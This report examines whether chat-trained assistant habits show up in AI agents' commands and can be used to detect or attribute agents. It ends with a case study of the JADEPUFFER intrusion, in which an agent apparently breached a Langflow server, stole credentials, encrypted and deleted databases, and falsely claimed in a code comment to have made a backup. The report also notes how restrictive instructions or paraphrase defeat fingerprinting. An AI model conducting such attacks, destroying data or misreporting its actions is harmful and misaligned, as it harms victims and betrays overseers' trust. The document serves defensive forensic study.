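# Assistant Habits in AI Agents' Actions, and Whether They Survive Adversarial Fine-Tuning

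## Assistant habits, agent actions and how a tell is measured

Language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have a recognisable way of writing. They announce what they are about to do, number their steps and praise the user's question. Such recurring features are called *assistant habits*, and the usual explanation for them is chat training, which turns a general text predictor into an assistant. The same models now also run shell commands, edit code, call software tools and click through websites. Habits from conversation may carry over to these actions, which could let someone who sees only the actions work out that a language model took them. An *action-level tell* is any feature of an agent's commands, tool calls, code or clicks that supports such a guess.

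Security teams, website operators and software maintainers have reasons to want such tells. Whether they can rely on these tells depends on whether observers can recognise agents from their actions, whether chat training causes the recognisable features, and whether those features survive deliberate attempts to remove them. These are separate questions, because a detector could work very well for reasons unrelated to chat training, and a real effect of chat training could disappear after one line of instructions.

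### From text predictor to agent

A developer starts by training a network on a huge collection of books, news articles, code and forum threads to predict how a document continues. The result is a *base model*, which *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares to an author who can write many characters. It tends to continue a terse script tersely, and to explain every line when it continues a beginner's tutorial.

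*Chat post-training* comes next. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents it for a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released with their training data and intermediate versions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In direct preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of better and worse responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it writes its own answers and earns a reward for those that pass a check. Chat training can remove habits as well as add them. For example, the developers adjusted the preference data for the conversational version of Olmo 3 to encourage concise replies.

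On its own, a model only produces text. To act, it needs a *harness*, the software that supplies its instructions and tools and carries out its actions. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, gives four conditions: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; tools; management of the text the model sees; and at least one control that does not depend on the model obeying it. Claude Code is a harness, and Claude is the model inside it. Some writers call the harness a "scaffold", though *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that others reserve that word for the parts that exist before a run begins. The model and harness together make an *agent*. For example, when an agent is asked to fix a bug, the model requests a file and the harness returns its contents. The model then proposes an edit and asks for a test run, the harness reports a failure, and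 the model tries again.

A *trace* is the record of all this that an observer can see. *AgentTrace* (2026) writes it as $\tau = [(a_1,o_1),\dots,(a_L,o_L)]$, where each $a$ is what the model passed to a tool and each $o$ is what came back, either a success or a type of error. A website operator instead sees clicks, scrolls and keypresses, and *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) adds the time between actions. A developer who runs the agent locally can also read the model's messages. Because tools, instructions and error messages shape every step, *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a trace as a joint product of the model and its execution environment.

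### Three habits and where they could show

*Narration* is a running account of what one is doing, is about to do or has just done. *Structured enumeration* is dividing work into numbered steps, headings and labelled parts. *Politeness* covers "please", thanks, compliments and offers of further help.

Some evidence from chat comes from tasks that resemble shell work. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) tested 76 chat models on 304 prompts that need only a short answer. For 118 of the prompts, the right answer was a single line of code or a single command, such as `wc -l file.txt` to count the lines in a file. The paper counts the characters in each reply beyond the shortest sufficient answer. On the one-line tasks, the median excess was 1.5 characters for Grok 4 Fast and 155 for GPT-4.1 mini, and much of the surplus across models consisted of headings,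 explanations and repeated code. These replies were addressed to a person, though, and an agent in a harness could put the same surplus in a message beside the command and leave the command itself bare.

The habits also shift from one model version to the next. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for measuring models' manner, gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a politeness score of 0.47 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a score of −0.07. The score for structured formatting fell less, from 0.70 to 0.50. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers that GPT-6.2 Astra is more concise and direct by default than earlier models. A detector that relies on courtesy may therefore work less well on newer models.

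Some actions leave much more room for assistant habits than others. The table lists actions from those with the most free text to those with none. A commit message is the note a programmer attaches to a saved change, and a pull request is a proposal to merge such changes into a project.

| Channel | Room for free text | What a habit might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Commit messages and pull requests | Paragraphs | A summary with headings and a numbered list of changes |
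| Comments in code | Sentences, almost anywhere | "First, load the configuration" |
| Status lines that a script prints | A line at a time | "Step 2 of 4: installing packages" |
| Form fields on a website | A paragraph in a message box, none in a date field | Thanks at the end of a contact form |
| Tool arguments | A phrase, where the tool has a field for one | "List files in the current directory" |
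| Search queries | A few words | A full, courteous question in place of two keywords |
| Bare commands | File names and little else | A file called `step1_results.txt` |
| Clicks and scrolls | None | Nothing to read, only order, position and timing |

A setting with more room for writing does not always give a better tell. A model's full sentences blend in with what people write in pull requests, but a single polite line stands out in a shell session because people rarely explain themselves there.

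### A disk-space check, written twice

Suppose a server is running out of disk space. An administrator types one line:

```
df -h /; du -sh /var/* | sort -h | tail -5
```

The first command reports how full the disk is. The rest measures everything directly under the directory `/var`, sorts it by size and shows the five largest items. An agent with all three habits might send this instead:

```
# Step 1: Check overall disk usage
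echo "=== Step 1: Disk usage ==="
df -h /
# Step 2: Find the largest items under /var
echo "=== Step 2: Largest items ==="
du -sh /var/* 2>/dev/null | sort -rh | head -5
echo "Done! Please review the results above."
```

Both versions fetch the same information, and five of the seven lines in the longer one add nothing to it. A classifier could count habit tells such as the two comments, the three lines that only print text, the numbered steps, the rows of equals signs and the "please". It could also use the longer version's choices between near-equivalent commands, which would remain if someone deleted all the commentary. The longer version discards error messages with `2>/dev/null` and sorts from largest to smallest, while the administrator sorts from smallest to largest.

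Which habits an observer can see depends on which records they have. Bash, the most common shell, skips comments and runs `echo` as a built-in command, without starting a separate program. A log of the programs that ran on the server would therefore show `df`, `du`, `sort` and `head` for the agent, and `df`, `du`, `sort` and `tail` for the administrator. The narration, numbering and politeness would not appear in that log, but an investigator who recovers the script can still see them.

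Comments alone are weak evidence even then. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning* (2025) compared solutions to programming problems by people and by three models, and found frequent comments in both. The content of comments may be more useful. *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), an entry in a competition to detect model-written code, gave its classifiers the density of comments and the share of verbs in them.

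### Signs that are not habits

Timing is one of several other things that can give an agent away. In the browser experiments of Lugoloobi and colleagues, the classifier relied more on the length and regularity of the pauses between actions than on the actions themselves, until the researchers added random delays and retrained it.

An agent's harness also leaves identifiable traces. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, ran three open-source browsing frameworks on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, and could still tell them apart. For example, AutoGen sent inconsistent descriptions of its browser, while Browser Use broke the rules for one group of web headers. Because the model was the same, these differences cannot come from anything it learned in chat training.

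An agent may also identify itself in a browser identification string or a commit message that credits the tool. A developer may also build in a watermark, a statistical pattern placed in the output so that someone can recognise the output later. Habits differ from both because nobody put them there to identify the agent.

*Detection* means deciding whether a language model is acting, rather than a person or a fixed script, and *attribution* means deciding which model or harness it is. Lugoloobi and colleagues study only attribution. They assume that the website's visitor has already been identified as an agent, and they included no human visitors, so their high scores don't measure how often such a system would mistake a person for a machine.

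### Why a command might come with commentary

Narrated commands appear in real attacks, such as the JADEPUFFER intrusion. The obvious explanation is chat post-training, which rewards responses that readers find clear and helpful. A model could carry that style into its commands.

Pretraining could produce the same thing. The web has many tutorials with numbered steps and a comment on every line of code, and a base model trained on them can write in that style without any chat training.

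An agent may describe its commands because the harness includes a field for descriptions. The file *claude_agent/tools/bash.rs*, on the code-documentation site docs.rs, defines a shell tool with a field for a "clear, concise description" of each command, in five to ten words. Documentation on Mintlify for a similar tool pairs the command `git status` with the description "Check git status". Anthropic's *Bash tool*, by contrast, lists a field for the command and another for restarting the session. The same model could therefore label every command in one harness and none in another.

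A person may also have pasted in code that a model wrote. *Ghost in the Shell Script* describes asking Claude for a small function that repairs a common mistake with the version-control program Git, then saving it, comments included, in the file that Bash loads at start-up. Anyone who examined that computer would find neatly narrated code that no agent had put there.

A detector that flags a narrated command is right whether the narration came from chat training, tutorials or the harness, because in each case a language model chose the command. If a person pasted in text that a model wrote, the narration is no longer evidence that a model acted. The claim that chat training causes the narration also requires ruling out tutorials and harness instructions.

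Running a chat-trained model and its base model on the same task, with the same harness and instructions, would help show whether chat training causes the narration. Chat training is the likely cause if only the chat-trained model narrates, and is not needed to explain the narration if both models narrate equally. Repeating both runs without the harness's requests for descriptions would show how much those requests add. Suitable models are public. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes models, used three base models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. With these versions, and a line of Olmo 3 that skips supervised fine-tuning and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, a researcher could look for the step at which narration appears.

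The chat template, a format with special markers that chat models expect, complicates the swap. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that a small Qwen base model produced gibberish when given this template. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), on models' tendency to defer to a user's opinion, offers a way to separate the effects of format from those of training by testing every version of each model with input both in the chat template and as plain text.

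A harder problem is that base models now encounter chat data during training. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data in the later part of base training, and *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that recent base models may have learned from other models' output. Part of the assistant's character may predate this exposure. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers found an internal direction associated with the assistant in two chat-trained models and pushed the matching base models along it. The base models tended to respond by writing as helpful human characters. If a base model narrates its commands, the cause would therefore be uncertain, but if only its chat-trained counterpart does so, that would be strong evidence that the habit comes from chat training.

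### Scoring a detector

The *true-positive rate* is the share of real cases, here agents, that a detector flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of other cases, here people or fixed scripts, that it flags wrongly. Either rate means little alone, because anyone can raise the true-positive rate by accepting more false positives. *Humanly* (2026), a writing environment that checks whether a person or an agent is typing, reports both. Its detector caught 85.0% of agent submissions and flagged no human ones. Claude Opus 4.8, acting as judge, caught 90.0% but also flagged 5.9% of the people. The code-detection entry *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* included a much more cautious rule, which wrongly flagged only 0.1% of human code and caught 10.3% of the models' code.

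When agents are rare, even a small false-positive rate can make most alarms false. If agents run 100 of 10,000 sessions, a detector with the 90.0% detection rate and 5.9% false-positive rate above flags 90 agents and about 584 people, so only about one alarm in seven is correct. Telling agents from people is especially hard on programmers' workstations. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) points out that both agents and developers edit files, install packages, run tests and open encrypted connections all day.

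Precision is the share of a detector's flags that are correct, and *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and the true-positive rate. For attribution, *top-1 accuracy* is the share of traces for which the system's first choice of model is correct. A *closed-set test* uses only traces from models the system was built to recognize. An *open-set test* adds traces from other models, which the system should label as unknown.

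The difference is large in practice. Wang and colleagues tested 24 models in three coding harnesses and reached a closed-set top-1 accuracy of 91.39% to 98.89%, depending on the harness. When they added models that the system had not been trained on, balanced accuracy, which gives the familiar and unfamiliar groups equal weight, was about 80%. Someone investigating an intrusion usually faces the open-set problem, because the attacker may have used a model that the investigator has no data on.

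## How chat post-training changes a model's writing

The origin of assistant habits is easier to test in a model's prose than in its commands. Researchers have already compared the writing of base models and their chat-trained versions, using human writing as a reference point.

### Base and chat models with the same opening

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025), a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, compared the vocabulary, grammatical features and rhetorical features of human texts with those of texts that variants of Llama 3 and GPT-4o wrote from the same prompts. The models differed systematically from people, and the differences persisted in larger models. Base models already differed from people, and chat post-training (instruction tuning) increased the differences.

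*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that essays written with a language model had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote alone. Even when users asked only for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, while people revising essays typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. These comparisons included no base models, so they don't show whether the style comes from post-training.

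Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a more tightly matched test in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*. They had pairs of base and chat-trained models, such as Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version, continue the openings of scientific abstracts, stories, opinion pieces, college essays and news articles. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original and filtered out degenerate base-model text. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 98.5% of the chat-trained models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero, another detector, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%.

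There is a catch, which is that detectors learn from samples of machine text. If most of those samples come from chat models, a detector will miss base models simply because it has seen few of them. Anand and colleagues also used a measure that involves no detector. For each position $i$ in a text of $N$ words, they found $\ell_i$, the length of the longest run of words starting there that also appears in a large collection of text from before 2023. The average is the text's *overlap density*:

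$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i$$

In all five kinds of writing, human continuations scored highest, base models came next and chat-trained models scored lowest. This consistency makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to how the detectors were trained.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2-3B the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and compared the words each used to continue them. The Instruct version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words and the base version 0.6 times. For "underscore" the rates were 124.9 and 4.3. The Instruct version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and 813 of those were also more common in its text than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

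To see whether human ratings could produce this vocabulary, Juzek and Ward showed people pairs of abstracts of similar length and content, one of which contained more of the overused words. Across 4,039 ratings, people preferred that version 52.4% of the time. It seems plausible that training on a huge number of such choices turns a slight preference into a strong habit, but the experiment did not train a model on the ratings. The two versions of Llama also differ in more than preference training, since the Instruct version had instruction tuning, safety training and optimisation for using tools.

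### Where the two models part ways

Overusing "nuanced" is not very similar to narrating or numbering one's steps. Juzek and Ward's counts also exclude remarks such as "Certainly, here is ...", which they had GPT-4o delete first. An older study, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), is more relevant to these habits. It compared models token by token, where a token is the word or piece of a word that a model produces in a single step.

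They had a chat model write a reply, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they then gave the base model the question and the reply so far, and looked up the rank $\eta$ that the base model assigned to the chat model's token. A position is *unshifted* if $\eta = 1$, *marginal* if $\eta$ is 2 or 3, and *shifted* if $\eta > 3$. Across 1,000 examples, an average of 77.7% of tokens were unshifted and 14.5% were marginal. That leaves 7.8% shifted, slightly more than the 5% to 7% the paper reports for its three pairs of models.

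The shifted tokens look a lot like assistant habits. "Thank", "Hello", "Great" and "glad" open a reply politely. "Here", "including" and "1" lead into lists. "Remember" introduces a closing reminder, and words like "However", "cannot" and "sorry" appear in warnings and refusals. Facts mostly appeared at unshifted positions. For example, when asked about a dog breed, both the base and chat models ranked "Chihuahua" first.

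The base and chat models agree on 77.7% of tokens, even though Pangram easily tells their writing apart, because the token test gives the base model the chat model's own text at every step. The base model never has to start a reply itself. Given "Thank you for asking! The", it continues fluently with the answer, but without that text it might repeat the question or invent new ones. The 77.7% therefore measures how well a base model can continue text in the assistant's style, and is weak evidence of how often it would adopt that style unprompted.

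A few tokens can be enough to make a base model write more like a chat model. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which a smaller chat-trained model supplied stylistic tokens such as "Sure" to a base model with 70 billion parameters. The base model's continuations then narrowed to the range typical of chat models. Lin and colleagues got a similar result with a prompt containing general instructions and three example answers, which began by affirming the question, listed items or steps in detail and ended with a summary. With this prompt, base versions of Mistral and Llama 2 matched or beat their chat-trained counterparts on the researchers' tests. An agent's instructions could presumably draw out the same habits.

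*The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated the token comparison on models trained for mathematics and reasoning. After supervised fine-tuning, 78.9% of positions were unshifted and 5.5% were shifted, close to the 2023 figures. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, changed the base model's choices much less. Many of the shifts after supervised fine-tuning involved formatting and the phrasing of solutions, which suggests that models learn more of the style from imitating example answers than from being rewarded for correct ones.

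Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, change differently from ordinary chat models over the course of a reply. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a reasoning model based on Qwen with smaller models from the same family. Ordinary chat models drift back towards their base models as a reply gets longer, as Lin and colleagues also found. The reasoning model's disagreement with non-reasoning models instead fell to about 20% of positions and then rose again to about 30%. Most of the disagreement came in the first few tokens of each sentence, with words such as "wait", "perhaps", "let" and "alternatively". A small reasoning model agreed with the large one throughout, so the difference in size can't fully explain the disagreement.

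This matters for agents because "Let me check" is narration. If a habit recurs at the start of every sentence, it has many chances to appear in a long run, whereas a polite greeting might appear once. But the harness may hide the reasoning, and then an observer would benefit only if some of it appeared in the commands.

### Is the change only superficial?

The token results became a main piece of evidence for the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that models learn nearly all their knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training mostly teaches them which format to use with people. Critics object that performance on many tasks keeps improving with a lot more post-training, when a little should be enough if the model already had the ability. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes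 this objection.

They trace part of the dispute to vague terms and propose a definition. Let $\theta$ be a model's weights and $T_\delta$ the task of reaching a score of at least $\delta$. The task's complexity, given the model, is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score with the model's help:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

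The program includes any extra data, prompts or weights it needs. Nobody can compute the exact minimum length, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs and used their lengths as upper bounds. With a pretrained model, programs could achieve strong performance but could take megabytes or even gigabytes. Post-training shortened them by several orders of magnitude, in some cases to a few kilobytes. On this account both sides are partly right, because the base model has the ability and post-training makes it far easier to reach.

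*Represented but misread* found that post-training altered weights in the early layers of the models it studied and affected the quality of their judgments, as well as their output format. These results are harder to reconcile with the view that post-training makes only superficial changes. But the disagreement over that view is about knowledge and judgment. Neither side denies that post-training changes style, and on either view it would produce the assistant habits.

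### Telling one chat model from another

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, found that models write differently enough to be identified, so their habits can help with attribution as well as detection. They collected 11,000 replies from each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and trained a classifier on 10,000 from each. It identified the right model for 97.1% of the remaining replies. They then repeated the test with four smaller instruction-tuned models and the base versions of those four, and altered the text to see what the classifier needed. The table gives their reported accuracies, in per cent.

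| Version of the text | Five chat services | Four instruction-tuned models | Four base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1 | 96.3 | 87.3 |
| Words in random order | 88.9 | 88.9 | 68.3 |
| Formatting marks only | 73.1 | 77.7 | 38.5 |
| Paraphrased | 91.4 | 92.2 | 71.7 |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8 | 92.7 | 74.0 |
| Summarised | 58.1 | 57.5 | 44.7 |
| Random guessing | 20 | 25 | 25 |

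Word choice accounts for much of the difference between the models' writing. GPT-4o favoured "certainly" and "such as", for example, while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". Shuffling the words destroys grammar and argument but lowers the classifier's accuracy on the chat services by only about eight points. Paraphrasing and translation change the words but lower accuracy even less, so the models must also differ in what they include. GPT-4o went into more depth, while Claude kept to the main points.

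Formatting looks most like a product of chat training. Headings, bold type and lists alone were enough to identify the instruction-tuned models 77.7% of the time, but they helped little with base models, which mostly write plain text. The other differences between those two columns could partly come from the prompts, because the instruction-tuned models answered chat questions while the base models continued web pages.

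In the paraphrasing test, Sun and colleagues trained a new classifier on paraphrased text and tested it on more paraphrased text. The result shows that identifying information survives paraphrasing, but not that a classifier trained on ordinary replies would recognize replies someone had paraphrased to avoid recognition.

Two further experiments give stronger evidence about the cause because the researchers changed the training itself. When they fine-tuned base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy at telling the two apart dropped from 96.5% to 59.8% (chance is 50%). They also fine-tuned one copy of the base model Qwen2.5-7B on replies from Llama and another on replies from Gemma, and a classifier could tell the two resulting models apart 98.9% of the time. The example replies used in post-training can therefore override much of the difference between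 base models, or create a difference where there was none. A familiar writing style may thus come from the model that produced the training data rather than the model that is running.

A model's own style can remain recognizable even when it is asked to write like someone else. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models imitated reviews by particular people, and each model's imitations still formed a separate cluster. Some models had a wider range than others, so imitation may hide their style better.

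### System prompts and agent wrappers

Companies usually give a public-facing model a hidden *system prompt*, instructions that set its role and manner, and often documents to consult. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes a tool for identifying the underlying model by asking it questions. A good question gets different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model under different instructions. The most useful ones included "Who created you?" and requests for something harmful, since the wording of a refusal varies between models and changes little with the system prompt.

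LLMmap identified 42 model versions with 95.3% accuracy using eight questions, and with about 90% accuracy using three. The test used system prompts and document set-ups that were not in the classifier's training data. When the researchers left a model out of training and added its signature to the database afterwards, accuracy averaged about 81%. A defence that blocked or replaced answers to the questions about identity and harm cut accuracy by more than half, but an attacker who switched to other kinds of questions did about as well as before.

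An investigator reading a log cannot question the intruder. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) comes a little closer to that situation by using only ordinary conversation. A second model chatted with agents built from six underlying models (most of them chat-trained) and 40 system prompts, on topics such as customer support and negotiation. A simple classifier that used words, character sequences, punctuation and message length identified the underlying model 98% of the time. The test used cross-validation across the whole dataset and did not hold out system prompts, so it is less demanding than LLMmap's in that respect.

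The system prompt also affects a model's writing. White and colleagues trained another classifier to decide whether two conversations came from agents with the same prompt. Both agents used the same underlying model, and the prompts were new to the classifier. They scored it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random matching pair above a random non-matching one, where guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.77 with one conversation per agent and 0.94 with 50. In a smaller test, having GPT-4o mini reword every message lowered the AUC by 0.10. Much of what looks like a model's own style may therefore come from its instructions.

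Results were much worse when the model was part of a working agent. *From Lab to Wild* (Siposova, 2026) describes the security company Lasso's own experiment with LLMmap. Lasso put each of 13 models into a customer-service bot, an email assistant and a research assistant, all with tools, giving 39 combinations for each set-up.

| Set-up | Exact model identified | At least the right family or vendor |
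|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 61.5% | 87.2% |
| Ordinary agent | 51.3% | 87.2% |
| Agent told to reply in German | 38.5% | 59.0% |
| Agent with restrictive instructions | 17.9% | 48.7% |

With so few cases, the drop in LLMmap's accuracy from bare model to ordinary agent could be chance, but the drop under restrictive instructions is too large to be chance. Those instructions told the agent to refuse to identify itself, follow a rigid output format and call a tool on every turn. LLMmap's confidence scores also stopped separating right answers from wrong ones in the German and restrictive set-ups, so a user could not have used the scores to identify the wrong answers and discard them.

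This is a vendor's test of somewhat old models, nearly half of them versions of Llama, with one restrictive prompt and one foreign language. Even on the bare models, the classifier's accuracy was well below LLMmap's published figures, so the agent layer can't explain all of the shortfall. Siposova also didn't retrain the classifier on agents' replies, which might have recovered some accuracy, as retraining did for paraphrased text. Still, the classifier, which was trained on conversation, did badly with a fixed format and constant tool calls, both of which are ordinary in agent work.

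### From replies to commands

The matched continuations and the fine-tuning experiments make a good case that post-training produces much of the assistant style in prose. Applying this conclusion to actions is difficult, partly because commands contain so little text. Sun and colleagues' classifier kept improving until it had about 256 tokens of a reply. It reached around 50% accuracy from the first token alone, but that token was often a word like "Certainly", and a shell command has to start with the name of a program. The syntax and the task determine much of the rest of the command.

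People who rate chat replies may reward a courteous opening or a clear list, but neither helps a shell command succeed. Training for tool use could therefore remove these habits from commands. Or they might survive in comments and printed status lines, where they don't harm the result and so are less likely to be trained away. None of the comparisons above between base and chat-trained models used shell commands, so they don't show which happens.

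Post-training may affect what models do as well as how they write. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models predicted people's behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. The gap was small on average but grew across generations of Qwen models. If something similar holds for agents, post-training could influence which commands a model picks and in what order, even when the model writes no commentary.

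## The JADEPUFFER intrusion: commentary inside attack code

On 1 July 2026, the cloud-security company Sysdig described an attack in which the intruder's code was full of plain-English comments. Some gave reasons for choosing particular databases, and others numbered the parts of a test. Sysdig concluded that a language model had run the whole operation, and listed the comments first among its reasons. The investigators also had other evidence, so we can examine how much the comments prove on their own.

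### What the attacker did

In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) calls this intrusion the first documented case of agentic ransomware, meaning an extortion attack that a language model carries out from start to finish. JADEPUFFER is Sysdig's name for the operator. The attack began with a known flaw in an internet-facing copy of Langflow, an open-source tool for building applications on language models. The agent searched that machine for passwords and access keys, looked for other services on the internal network and set up a task that kept contacting the attacker's server. Its real target was a separate database server, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals, left a ransom demand and then deleted entire databases.

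The extortion was botched because the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. The code generated a random encryption key, displayed it once, and never stored or sent it.

Sysdig's researchers could read the comments because they had captured the *payloads*, the pieces of code that the attacker sent to the victim's machines. There were more than 600, and the researchers had to decode them. As in the disk-space example, a defender with only a list of the programs that ran would not have seen the comments.

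### Four lines of evidence

Clark begins with what the report calls self-narrating code. One comment described a group of databases as "High-ROI" (high return on investment) targets. Another line gave a database's size as the reason for deleting it too. The agent labeled five tests "Test 1" to "Test 5", each with a short description, and after cleaning up, it wrote a file to record that it had done so. Clark argues that language models annotate throwaway code like this by default, while people don't. These examples show two of the three assistant habits, narration and structured enumeration. The third, politeness, doesn't appear in the code that Sysdig published.

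The agent also corrected its mistakes quickly. It created an administrator account on the target, but its login failed. Twelve seconds later, it tested two possible causes at once. Thirty-one seconds after the failure, it sent 15 lines of code that deleted the faulty account and rebuilt it by a different method, and the next login worked. Other corrections were just as specific. For example, when a storage service replied in a different format from the one requested, the agent's next payload read the new format.

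Clark also reports that the target presented planted text in ordinary language, and that the agent did something that made sense only if it had understood the text. This happened again in sessions weeks apart. But Clark doesn't publish the text, describe the action or say how fast the agent responded, so outsiders can't rule out that a person read the text.

The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example from Bitcoin's developer documentation, so a model could have reproduced it from memory. However, the address belongs to a working wallet, which has received about 46 bitcoin over 737 transactions. Clark leaves open whether the model produced the address from its training data or the operator supplied a wallet they controlled.

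| Evidence | Could it be an assistant habit? | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Comments and numbered steps | Yes | A model wrote the code |
| A specific fix within 31 seconds | No, since it depends on ability and speed | No unaided person was writing the commands |
| A sensible response to planted text | No, though chat training may make a model more willing to follow such text | A person or a language model was reading, and not a fixed script |
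| A payment address from documentation | No, since a model would have memorised it in pretraining | Very little, because a person could have copied or owned it |

Clark calls these four independent lines of evidence, but they support different conclusions. The comments suggest that a model wrote the code, which could have happened days before the attack. The quick fixes and the response to planted text suggest that a model was choosing what to do during the attack. This second claim is stronger, and it doesn't depend on the comments.

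### Rival explanations for the comments

A careful human programmer might comment everything. Clark finds it implausible that a person would do so in disposable code, which seems right, but gives no count of how often human attackers comment their code. The comparison of programming solutions described earlier found frequent comments in both people's and models' code, but those were solutions to set problems, where the writer has more reason to be clear than an intruder does.

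A second possibility is that someone wrote a fixed attack program in advance, perhaps with a model's help. Such a program could contain any number of general comments, but its author would not have known which of this victim's databases was the largest. Some of JADEPUFFER's comments include such details about the target, which is evidence against a fixed program. The specific corrections are also evidence against it.

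It is harder to rule out a person who used a chatbot during the attack, pasting in each result and running whatever code came back. The comments would look the same, including the ones about the victim's databases, but the timing can help distinguish this person from an agent. Clark compares the 31-second fix with how long a person would need to diagnose the error and write the correction alone, which is the wrong comparison for someone with a chatbot. Such a person might barely manage two rounds of copying and pasting in 31 seconds, but is much less likely to have kept up a similar pace over hundreds of payloads, so an agent is the better explanation.

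An attacker could also add comments to make investigators blame a machine, and nothing in the comments rules this out. But it would be an odd choice for someone who wants to be paid, and it wouldn't explain the speed.

Even if an agent wrote the comments, they don't show that chat training caused them. Sysdig could not see the system prompt or the agent's configuration, and Clark does not name the model, so harness instructions and tutorials remain possible causes. Clark's statement that models narrate by default is a general observation about today's models. (Working out which model is behind a set of commands is a separate problem, with its own experiments.)

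### The backup that nobody found

Before deleting the databases, the agent wrote in a comment that it had already backed up the data to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence that it had. The encryption claim in the ransom note was also doubtful, because the database's default settings provide weaker encryption than the note described.

The comment is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but it doesn't show that the backup existed. This matters to the victim because a backup would mean that someone had stolen the customer data as well as deleted it. The model may have planned a copy and never made it, misread the result of an earlier step, or produced a sentence that often appears before a deletion in the code it was trained on.

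Clark does find the commentary useful, because defenders can learn from it what an attacker is trying to do. An investigator could reasonably use the comment about the backup to decide which server to check first.

### Outside reactions and a second campaign

In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, Scholes (2026) quotes Aaron Walton of the security company Expel, who complains that many second-hand reports applied the name JADEPUFFER to the model and overlooked the operator. Walton thinks a person directed the agent and was an amateur, because they neither made sure to keep the decryption key nor supplied their own Bitcoin address.

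The lost key supports Walton's view. The address is weaker support, because Clark had left open who owned it. Clark also reported that the agent connected to the database server with an administrator's password that Sysdig never saw it find, so a human operator may have provided it. None of this conflicts with the claim that a model chose the individual commands.

ZeroFox, another security company, said the payloads autonomous agents produce are unreliable and likely to lead to broken extortion demands. It had not seen anyone selling ready-made kits for agent attacks.

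*JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026), published on 20 July, describes the same operator returning to the same Langflow machine with a program built to encrypt the files of trained AI models. This time the program protected its encryption keys so that the operator could unlock the files later. *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Sysdig linked the two campaigns through the contact address for ransom payments. Sysdig had already published that address, so anyone could have copied it, but an imitator would gain little by sending victims to someone else's mailbox.

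The second report contains much less narration. When the agent failed to download the encryption program, it wrote and revised a series of scripts and had a workaround in under five and a half minutes. Clark calls this change of plan "an agentic tell" and compares it with the 31-second fix. The one script that Sysdig published in full has four numbered labels, such as "Step 4: Verify". The labels are short and don't explain the reason for any step, so a person could easily have written them.

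Clark also says the agent documented what the encryption program could do, citing the program's built-in help text. This is weak evidence, because programmers routinely write help text for command-line tools.

The numbering continued in the second campaign, at least in this script, but the published material from that campaign shows no running commentary on motives. The operator may have changed the model or its instructions, or may have read Sysdig's first report and told the agent to stop explaining itself. The task was also different, with no databases to rank. One script is not enough to choose between these explanations. In both campaigns, the agent corrected errors quickly.

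### How easily an attacker can remove the comments

ReliaQuest's *A Defender's Field Guide to Spotting AI in Attacks* lists many signs like those Clark found, including heavy commenting in short scripts, a very uniform comment style, unnecessary helper functions and unfilled placeholder text. Careless copying from a chatbot can also leave curly quotation marks, stray formatting symbols, emojis or an opening such as "Certainly!" in the code. ReliaQuest gives more weight to calls to nonexistent software libraries, which models sometimes invent.

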